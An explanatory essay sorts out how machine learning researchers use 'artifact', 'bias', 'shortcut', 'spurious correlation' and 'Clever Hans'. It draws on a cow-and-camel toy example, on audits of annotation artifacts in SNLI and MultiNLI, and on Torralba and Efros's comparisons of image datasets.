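# What machine learning researchers mean by artifact, bias, shortcut, spurious correlation and Clever Hans

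## Two distinctions and a verdict behind the five words

In machine learning, a computer program picks up a pattern from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Sometimes the pattern gives right answers for a reason nobody wanted. For example, a program that seems to recognise cows may be recognising the grass they stand on. Researchers call this an artifact, a bias, a shortcut, a spurious correlation or a Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people asking them. Researchers often treat the names as synonyms. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), for instance, begins with "Shortcuts, also described as Clever Hans behavior, spurious correlations, or confounders".

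It is hard to tell what kind of thing that sentence is about. A correlation is a property of a dataset and can be computed before any model exists, whereas Clever Hans behaviour is a property of a model. A confounder, in the statistician's sense, is a common cause in the world that makes two other things vary together. A reader who hears that a dataset "contains shortcuts" therefore cannot tell whether anyone has found a model using one. Steinmann and colleagues make the distinction a few pages later, where they place the correlation in the data and say that a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

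Other recent papers blur other distinctions. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) describe shortcuts as "spurious correlations in the data" that do well on benchmarks and then fail. They cite *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), but that paper said this of decision rules, and only a rule that exploits a correlation can do well on a benchmark. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) write of models that rely on "uninformative artifacts". Yet in their own experiment they stamped a mark on every training image of the digit 6, which made the mark very informative. "Uninformative" must here mean something like "not what the model ought to use", which is a verdict, although the word sounds like a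 measurement. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) find the field "terminologically fractured across communities", but they add to the confusion themselves. They use "Clever Hans effect" for the behaviour of a model that relies on a misleading cue and fails when the cue changes, then begin the next paragraph with "Such spurious correlations are common across popular datasets", as if the behaviour and the correlations were the same thing.

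### Data, models and tests

Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels in photographs. The photographs are its inputs, and the correct answer for each, "cow" or "camel", is the label. A dataset is a finite collection of labelled examples. The examples come from a distribution, a usually unknown source that determines how often each kind of picture occurs, including how many show cows, how many of those cows are on grass, and in what light. A cue, which many papers call a feature, is any property of the input that may carry information about the label. The animal's outline and the grass are both cues, whether or not a model should use them.

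A model is a program with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the model's answers match the labels in the dataset as often as possible. The trained model implements a decision rule, which is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The people who set the task have their own rule in mind, called the intended solution. They use machine learning because they can almost never write that rule down in full. Which rule counts as intended is, as Geirhos and colleagues put it, "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

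Researchers test a trained model on examples that were not used in training. Usually they shuffle one collection at random and split it into a training set and a test set, so that both come from the same distribution. This is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) stress in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that researchers create this similarity themselves. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the two sets would resemble each other, which discarded the evidence of what stays stable from one writer to the next. An o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test uses examples from a distribution that differs from the training data in some chosen way, such as digits from new writers or pictures of cows on beaches.

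The two tests can give very different results. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on pictures that the same cameras had taken on other days, which is close to an i.i.d. test, and 41% at cameras not used in training, in the same region and with a similar mix of species. The background is an obvious possible cause, because it hardly changes at a fixed camera. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate still more than doubled at the new sites. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier's rule generalizes poorly to new sites, but much weaker evidence about which cue is responsible.

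### The grid

This vocabulary lets us draw two distinctions. A claim is dataset-level if its truth doesn't depend on which model is later trained on the data, and model-level if it is about what one particular trained model does. Separately, a claim is feature-level if it is about a single cue, and rule-level if it is about a whole decision rule. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of claim, and the cow example includes one of each.

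| | Feature-level | Rule-level |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset-level** | In this collection, grass goes with cows | The rule "grass means cow" would label 90% of this collection correctly |
| **Model-level** | This network's answer changes when someone swaps the grass for sand | This network scores 90% on an i.i.d. test and 10% once the backgrounds trade places |

A claim in the top row does not establish the one below it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an example from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. That is a fact about MNLI, and Ravuru and Srivastava say it leaves open whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They also trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI and edited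 suspicious cues out of the sentences while keeping the meaning. Although both models had trained on the same pairs, BERT's predictions shifted when cues for contradiction were removed, while RoBERTa was immune to cues of this kind.

Inferring sideways in the grid, from rule to cue or from cue to rule, is no safer. The camera-trap result is a finding about the rule, and it leaves the cue unidentified. The opposite gap, where the cue is known but the rule is not, is easier to see with numbers, so it is covered in an example below.

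### Whether the model may use the cue

The grid doesn't show whether a model is wrong to use the grass, because that depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known dataset of landbird and waterbird pictures, in which the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Even with the same pictures and the same network, the water is a distraction if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but it is the right thing to look at if the task is to classify them by habitat, and the bird's shape then becomes the distraction.

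*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers and concludes that whether a correlation is spurious rarely depends on a property of the data, and more often on what the developer or user intends or expects. This seems right about the data taken alone, but it doesn't make the verdict arbitrary. Once someone has specified the task and where the model will be used, it is a matter of fact whether relying on grass will cause errors there.

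Even with the task fixed, an unreliable cue may be worth keeping. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, discuss a version of MNIST in which the model must say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every setting. Its colour, red or green, predicts the label better than shape does in some settings, but which label each colour indicates varies between settings. Earlier work tried to make models ignore the colour. Eastwood and colleagues instead use the shape to guess labels for pictures from a new setting, then use those guesses to relearn what the colours indicate there. They prove that this can work if shape and colour are independent given the label and the setting. An unstable cue is therefore not necessarily illegitimate, though many papers treat it as such without comment.

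### Cows and camels in numbers

The animals come from a thought experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues imagined a network that had learned to "classify green landscapes as cows, and beige landscapes as camels", and that failed on cows at the beach. They cited Beery and colleagues, whose paper shows a commercial tagging service missing a cow by the sea but contains no camel classifier. Some retellings now present the story as a real experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, says that Beery and colleagues trained a network to tell camels from cows. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the story into simulated data, with the animal signal scaled down to a hundredth of the background signal. The figures that follow are also invented, and are simpler.

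Suppose a dataset holds 500 cows, 450 on grass and 50 on sand, and 500 camels, 50 on grass and 450 on sand. Of the 500 pictures with grass, 450 show cows, so

P(cow given grass) = 450 / 500 = 0.9,

against P(cow) = 0.5 for the collection as a whole. This is the top left cell of the grid, and it holds before any training starts. Now consider three decision rules that a network might end up with.

- Rule G looks only at the background. Grass means cow, sand means camel.
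- Rule S looks only at the shape of the animal, and is right in 95% of pictures whatever the background.
- Rule M looks at the shape when it is clear, which is the case in 80% of pictures, and is then always right. In the other 20% it falls back on the background and answers as G would.

Let *b* be the share of pictures in which the animal stands on its usual background, and suppose it is the same for cows and camels. Rule G is right in exactly those pictures, so its accuracy is *b*. S has an accuracy of 0.95 whatever *b* is, and M has an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2*b*. On an i.i.d. test, *b* is 0.9, as in the training data. A tester can also balance the backgrounds, which makes *b* 0.5, or reverse the original proportions, which makes it 0.1.

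| Rule | I.i.d. test | Backgrounds balanced | Proportions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| S (shape) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| M (shape, then background) | 98% | 90% | 82% |

The row for M rests on the assumption that the 200 pictures with an unclear shape have the same mix of animals and backgrounds as the other 800. Without it, M's accuracy on the original 1,000 pictures could be anywhere from 90%, if all 100 animals on an unusual background were in the unclear pictures, to 100%, if none were.

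Researchers run tests that closely resemble the balanced and reversed ones. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that image classifiers exposed to a highly predictive texture early in training scored high on test pictures where the texture matched the label. They often failed when the texture pointed to the wrong label or when the experimenters suppressed it.

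The example shows that a single dataset is compatible with all three rules. The value 0.9 is the same whichever rule a network has learned, and a good i.i.d. score doesn't identify the rule either. A network that scores 90% might implement G, or it might classify by shape and err on one picture in ten regardless of background. Bell and Wang make the stronger claim that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly.

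Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem to show this. A network had to tell stars from moons, and could do so by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, since stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. A simple network learned to use position. Geirhos and colleagues argue that nobody can tell these rules apart as long as the tests are i.i.d. That is true for their stars and moons, where position always matched the category, but it is a little too pessimistic for the cows and camels, where a tenth of the pictures are exceptions. On those exceptions alone, G scores 0%, M 80% and S 95%. An ordinary i.i.d. test therefore contains the evidence, but an overall average hides it.

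The average can also mislead someone choosing between rules. M has higher i.i.d. accuracy than S, 98% to 95%, but with balanced backgrounds M drops to 90% while S stays at 95%. The two rules are equally accurate at *b* = 0.75, so the better choice depends on how often animals appear on their usual background where the model is used.

The example also shows that even a correct finding about which features a model uses is little help in predicting how far its accuracy will fall. Both G and M use the background. If an experimenter cuts each animal out and pastes it onto the other background, G changes its answer every time, M changes its answer for one picture in five, and S never does. Somebody who checks only whether the background makes a difference will find that it does for both G and M, and may group them together. Yet when the proportions reverse, G is right only one time in ten, while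 M is still right more than four times in five. M is at least as accurate as G for every value of *b*.

It is also weak evidence about legitimacy. Guessing "camel" for a blurred shape on sand is sensible where most animals on sand are camels. A rule that worked like Eastwood and colleagues' method could also do better than M on the reversed pictures. It would learn from the clear pictures that sand now goes with cows, apply that to the unclear ones, and return to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 98%, while using the background as much as before.

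### Where the five words usually sit

Each of the five words fits one cell of the grid best. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) identifies dataset bias as a frequent source of shortcuts, which places the bias in the data and the shortcut in what a network learns from them. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), a Clever Hans effect occurs when a model bases its decisions on information that correlates spuriously with the information of interest, so the term describes both a model and a cue. A shortcut in the stricter sense is a whole rule. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow verbal instructions, defines an "intended policy", which takes the instruction as an input, and a "shortcut policy", which takes an irrelevant visual cue instead.

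None of the five terms belongs mainly in the top right cell, but a common kind of evidence does. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news collection, tests classifiers that use only each article's metadata. If such a classifier does well, the benchmark can be solved by a rule that ignores the text, and the audit concludes that "the benchmark, not the model, deserves scrutiny". Researchers tend to report results like this under the term "artifact".

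Researchers often use these terms more loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) refers to "artifacts learned during training", which applies a term for the data to the model. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) does the reverse when it calls for audits of clinical speech datasets for Clever Hans effects. So the assignments below are a first approximation.

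| Word | Most usual cell | What it would assert about the cows |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Dataset-level, feature-level | Grass goes with cows because of how someone gathered the pictures |
| Bias (of a dataset) | Dataset-level, feature-level | Cows on sand are rarer in the collection than in the world |
| Spurious correlation | Dataset-level, feature-level | Grass goes with cows, and a model should not count on it |
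| Clever Hans | Model-level, feature-level | The network answers "cow" correctly, but because of the grass |
| Shortcut | Model-level, rule-level | The network sorts by background, which works here and fails elsewhere |

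## Audits of text datasets: annotation artifacts

In the older sense used in experimental science, an artifact is a result that comes from the experimental arrangement and not from the natural phenomenon under investigation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Artifact*). Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, gives the example of the mesosome. For some years biochemists thought it was a new structure inside bacteria, but they were creating it when they prepared their samples for the microscope. Psychologists have to watch for demand effects, in which people in an experiment try to work out what they are expected to do and act accordingly.

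For Feest, an artifact is a conclusion that researchers draw from their data because they are wrong about how the data came about. Whether something is an artifact therefore depends partly on what they are trying to conclude. The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen define an artifact as involving a disturbance in the causal chain between the object of study and the data, where the researcher's interests determine what counts as a disturbance. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from their university, WashU, gives the example of kidney stones, which show up as sparkles in a sonogram. The sparkles are an artifact for an anatomist, because kidneys don't sparkle, but for a medical researcher they are a sign that something in the kidney is scattering the sound.

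An artifact can therefore be informative. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, treats artifacts as a third category beside signal and noise. A lens flare in a photograph is produced by the lens as well as the light, but unlike random noise, it helps a viewer locate the light source. The artifacts in text datasets are also informative.

### How workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

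The MNLI sentence pairs, in which "never" is associated with contradiction, belong to a task called natural language inference (NLI). The first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Each pair is labeled entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented SNLI, a collection of 570,152 such pairs, about a hundred times larger than earlier collections of its type.

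About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

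Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same method to build MultiNLI (MNLI). 387 workers wrote hypotheses for premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and travel guides. The training data covers only five of these genres. The "matched" test set covers the same five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

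Both teams checked their labels. For about 57,000 of the SNLI pairs, Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to choose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, and the majority matched the original writer's label in 91%. Agreement was high, but the workers judged one pair at a time. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) that nobody can find an artifact by inspecting individual examples, because it is visible only across the whole dataset.

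### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked at the collections as a whole. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and two-word sequences, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, so one might expect the classifier to do no better than always guessing the most common label.

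| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Two other classifiers gave similar results. The last two rows differ only slightly, even though the mismatched test is a kind of out-of-distribution test. The cues predict the label almost as well when the genre changes, presumably because workers wrote hypotheses the same way for the new premises. So an artifact can remain predictive on new data produced by the same procedure.

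To find out which words gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and each class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The fraction is how often the word and the class occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. If the three classes are equally common, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.10, whether it occurs five times or five thousand times. To keep rare words from topping the list, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts. With this correction, the PMI falls to about 0.03 for the word that occurs five times, but only to 1.06 for the word that occurs five thousand times.

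The top words on the list suggest how the workers wrote their hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which can replace "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral ones add details that the premise doesn't specify, with words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" is also common in contradictions, probably because many of the photos show dogs. Even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so the classifier's score must come from many small patterns in the workers' writing.

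Length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Many workers seem to have written true captions by deleting words from the original. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. In the example about dogs, the true caption contains "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number, and the caption that might be true adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". If they are right, the patterns resemble a demand effect. But they didn't collect captions again using a different example, so this is only a plausible explanation of the word lists.

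### From the dataset to the model

The list of words belongs in the top left cell of the grid because it links single cues to labels in a dataset. The 67% accuracy belongs in the top right because it shows that a rule can label two-thirds of SNLI's test pairs correctly without using the premise. The fastText classifier is a trained model, but it is used here only to show that such a rule exists.

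Gururangan and colleagues also conclude that successful NLI systems "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis". To support this, they divided each test set into Easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and Hard pairs, which it had not. They then tested three of the best systems of the time, which read both sentences. These are the results on SNLI.

| System | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
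|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

On matched MultiNLI the gap is wider, with DIIN at 87.6% on Easy pairs and 64.1% on Hard ones.

Gururangan and colleagues attribute most of the systems' success to the Easy pairs. But two-thirds of the SNLI test pairs are Easy, so the same would be true of a system that did equally well on both kinds. Such a system would have 67% of its correct answers on Easy pairs, and DIIN has about 72%. The 21-point gap between DIIN's accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs is more informative, but DIIN may not be using the same words as fastText. The Easy pairs may be easier for any reader, since some depend on simple facts such as that a dog is an animal, and the Hard pairs may include more doubtful labels. DIIN is doing more than fastText did, because a system that gave fastText's answers would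 score 0% on the Hard pairs.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) give better evidence in *HypoNLI* that the cues affect what a model learns. They searched the hypotheses for phrases that usually go with one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses with "video games" are contradictions. In one experiment they removed every SNLI training pair containing a phrase that went with a single label more than 70% of the time, which left 44% of the data. They trained the InferSent network once on the remaining pairs and once on a random sample of the same size. Compared with the random sample, training on the filtered pairs lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 86.4% on test pairs whose phrases point to the right label, and raised it from 56.0% to 61.5% on those whose phrases point to the wrong label. The network and the amount of data were the same, so the difference must come from which pairs it was trained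 on. This does not show that InferSent ignores the premise, which would need to be tested with controlled experiments on trained models.

Later papers are more careful about this step. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) takes a good hypothesis-only score to mean that the training data contain information about the labels, and treats whether models with access to both sentences use that information as a separate question. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) says that such a score "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". But just before that, it describes these tests as exposing "shortcut learning", which sounds like a claim about models.

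### No single example is wrong

In SNLI, one worker read that a woman selling bamboo sticks was talking to two men on a loading dock, and wrote that she was not taking money for any of her sticks. The pair is labeled contradiction, and the word "not" is one of the cues for that label, but the example itself is valid. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect" and that the problem lies in the sample, which contains too many sentences of certain kinds under certain labels.

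An artifact is thus different from a labelling error and from the mesosome, a structure the bacteria never had. With SNLI, researchers made a faulty inference. They took a high test score as a sign that a system could relate two sentences, assuming that nobody could find the label without reading both. On Feest's analysis, the artifact would be the mistaken conclusion about the system, but NLI researchers use the word for the pattern that makes the conclusion unsafe.

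Deleting bad examples cannot clean the dataset. If all the contradictions that contain "no" are removed, the remaining hypotheses with that word are neutral or entailed, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead, and later work on "competency problems" made this a formal requirement.

### Ten datasets and several names

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) audited ten datasets in a similar way at the same time. Their hypothesis-only model did clearly better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. To find "give-away" words, they used the conditional probability of a label given a word, the same quantity as P(cow given grass). In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, all 52 with "Nobody" were contradictions, as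 were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping".

Workers wrote the hypotheses in only two of the ten datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Relative to the score from always guessing the most common label, the gains were largest on these two, but two of the other datasets show that such cues can also arise in other ways.

- In SPR, software had filled in templates such as "X was sentient". The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system. It could guess that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false.
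- In FN+, the hypotheses were copies of the premise with a word replaced, and a bad replacement often produced bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 by hand. Of the hypotheses that the model had correctly classed as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly classed as not entailed.

The FN+ cue is an artifact of how the dataset was constructed, not of any writer's habits. The SPR cue is hardly an artifact, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not, and a person who reads English well would use that knowledge. Poliak and colleagues accept that using it is "not strictly wrong", but they want a test of inference to require the premise. They usually call what the model exploits "statistical irregularities". This term suits the mixed collection because it doesn't specify a cause, whereas "annotation artifacts" attributes the pattern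 to annotation.

Two years later Liu and colleagues listed "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" as names for the same phenomenon, and chose a fourth, "hypothesis-only bias". They credited the third name to Feng and colleagues, who had written about partial-input baselines, and the fourth to Poliak and colleagues, who had written about a hypothesis-only baseline. A baseline is a measuring tool, whereas a heuristic is a rule that someone or something follows, and a bias can belong to a dataset, a writer or a model. Liu and colleagues use "bias" in more than one of these ways, tracing it to the annotation process and also describing it as something that models capture in training.

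The original term, "annotation artifacts", is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses it interchangeably with "dataset artifacts" and "spurious correlations" for the patterns in SNLI.

### When a partial-input baseline fails

A hypothesis-only classifier is one kind of partial-input baseline. Feng and colleagues describe the general method, which is to cut every training and test example down to one part of the input, then train a model from scratch on the shortened examples and test it. Researchers have used it on questions about images, by leaving out the image, and on reading comprehension, by leaving out the question. A high score shows that the dataset is at least partly solvable in an unintended way. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, points out that the score doesn't identify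 which cue the model used.

A low score from a hypothesis-only baseline doesn't show that a dataset is sound, though some researchers had read it that way. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by building datasets with obvious artifacts that the baseline can't detect. In one, they made three copies of every SNLI pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label, so that the premise was just the word "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction". Because every hypothesis occurs once with each label, a hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance, but a model that is also given the premise can read the answer from it.

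A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so they designed another that neither baseline can detect. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determines the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
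| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label, although the two together determine it. If the nine combinations make up the whole dataset, both baselines perform at chance, while a model with the full input can label every example correctly.

Something similar may have happened with SICK, a real dataset and one of the ten that Poliak and colleagues audited. Their hypothesis-only model gave every pair the most common label. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple features, including the overlap in words between the two sentences, predicted SICK's labels well. A hypothesis-only model can't measure overlap because its input contains only one of the sentences.

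Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in SNLI. A BERT-based classifier scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. They say this one extra word solves 15% of the "hard" examples, because the 4.5-point gain is 15% of the 29.9 points the hypothesis-only version missed. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training examples included captions of people smiling at a camera.

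They call this an artifact because the extra word seems useless to a human reader. That label is less certain than the result with code words, because people who face a camera often smile, so "camera" does give weak evidence about the rest of the premise. The cue resembles the sentient experts in SPR, and whether it is an artifact depends on whether the task is to guess well or to reason from the whole premise. Even without this example, the artificial datasets show why a low score shouldn't be trusted.

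### Artifacts without human writers

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, replaced the SNLI workers with language models. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b the same instructions and a third of the training captions. They also tried PaLM 2 but dropped it because they agreed with only 77% of its labels in a sample.

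The labels were even easier to predict from the language models' hypotheses than from the human ones. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT scored 72% on the human sentences, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Much like the workers, the models used general words for entailments, added feelings and intentions for neutral sentences, and wrote contradictions by naming an activity that excludes the one in the caption. A classifier trained on the human sentences did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human ones.

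Proebsting and Poliak still call these patterns "annotation artifacts", although no human annotator wrote the sentences. The term makes sense if "annotation" refers to the procedure, which had stayed the same. Their results also offer some evidence for the suspicion about the dogs, because several give-away words come from the prompt. For example, "couch" points to contradiction in both Mistral's sentences and the human data. This suggests that the example influenced both the people and the models. Another possible explanation is that the language models had learned from SNLI itself. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to check this with models whose training data are public, but those models failed to write accurate entailments.

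### Artifacts that a detector should use

A good model should be able to do without the artifacts in SNLI, but artifacts can be the evidence that a deepfake detector is supposed to find. Deepfakes are realistic images or recordings made by a neural network. Buckner describes the checkerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures. These patterns arose from an interaction between the data and the step size of one of the network's operations, and engineers could reduce them once they understood this. Although the checkerboard is a defect for someone building a generator, a detector can legitimately use it as a cue because it comes from the process that the label "generated" refers to.

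As with the waterbirds, whether a cue is legitimate depends on the task. "Nobody" would be a legitimate cue in SNLI if the task were to identify which of the three instructions a worker was following.

A deepfake dataset can also contain artifacts in the SNLI sense. If its makers saved all the generated pictures in one file format and all the photographs in another, traces of the format would predict the label in that dataset, as would the checkerboard. Both would be by-products of a technical process, but only the checkerboard would help a detector with pictures from people who had chosen their file formats differently.

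## Comparisons between image datasets: dataset bias

Gururangan and colleagues looked for patterns within individual datasets, but computer vision researchers had earlier compared datasets with one another. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros tested whether a program could identify which of twelve object recognition datasets a picture came from. They called this game Name That Dataset.

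If every collection were a fair sample of the same visual world, nobody could tell which one a picture came from except by luck. Torralba and Efros trained a linear support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, on 1,000 random pictures from the training set of each of twelve collections. They tested it on 300 pictures from each test set and repeated the procedure 20 times. The best version named the right collection 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training pictures.

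Some of this is unsurprising, because the collections had different purposes. COIL-100, for example, showed household objects on a black background, while others held street scenes or landscapes. So Torralba and Efros also tried the game with only cars, cropped from the pictures in five collections. A classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Differences among the most recognisable cars may explain this. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often blocked part of the car.

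The classifier is only a measuring tool, as fastText was in the audit of SNLI. Its score shows that some rule can separate the collections, but not which cues that rule uses.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros also tested how well object classifiers trained on one collection work on others. They trained each classifier to find pictures that contain a car, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without from one of six collections, and tested it on all six. The classifier ranks the test pictures from most to least likely to contain a car, and its score, average precision, is high if the pictures with cars come near the top. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 5 because 50 of the 1,050 test pictures contained cars.

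| Training collection | Tested on the same collection | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

Results for a single training set can mislead, because the test sets are not equally hard. At finding people, a classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and an average of 33.9 on the other datasets, mainly because people in Caltech-101 and MSRC were much easier to find. These differences in difficulty cancel out in the overall fall from 53.4 to 27.5, because every test set has the same weight in both averages.

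Torralba and Efros present both experiments as evidence of dataset bias, but Name That Dataset shows that the collections can be told apart, while the car experiment shows that models trained on one collection work less well on pictures from elsewhere. Neither result implies the other. A program might recognise a collection by its file format, even though a car classifier trained on that collection works well on others. Conversely, suppose two collections hold the same kinds of pictures, but the people who labelled one of them counted vans as cars. Nobody could tell which collection a picture came from, yet a car classifier trained on one would be less accurate on the other.

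The size of the drop in scores depends on the training method as well as the data. Torralba and Efros consider the objection that the algorithms are to blame, since people grow up in limited surroundings and still learn to recognise cars anywhere. They answer that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will conclude that the side of a family sedan is also a car. This is a fair defence for extreme cases, but in milder ones a better algorithm might lose less accuracy with the same images.

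### Four sources of bias and no unbiased standard

Torralba and Efros suggest four reasons why the collections differ.

- Selection bias arises when a collection favours some kinds of picture, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
- Capture bias comes from the habits of photographers, who usually put the object in the centre. An image search for "mug" returned almost nothing but mugs with the handle on the right.
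- Category or label bias arises because people draw the boundaries of a category differently or use different names, such as "grass" and "lawn".
- Negative set bias concerns the pictures without the object, which have to stand for everything else in the world.

They tested the fourth separately. Each detector, a program that locates the cars in a picture, was trained on one collection as before. It was then tested on cars from that collection and on negatives, material without cars, from all six. Average precision fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. Presumably these detectors mistook some unfamiliar objects for cars. For ImageNet, whose negatives were more varied, average precision rose from 60.5 to 65.2.

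Torralba and Efros wanted to know how well a dataset represents the visual world, but they admit that they can't measure this directly. They would have to compare it with another dataset that stood for the world, "which could also be biased". They add that an unbiased picture of the world makes little sense without specifying the observer and the task, since a wandering person and a wandering bird see different things. They settled for the task of detecting common objects in the places where people usually are, and for tests that compare datasets with one another.

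If a program can tell two collections apart, they can't both be fair samples of the same world, but the test doesn't show which is the less fair sample. Comparing collections also can't reveal a bias they all share, such as every mug having its handle on the right.

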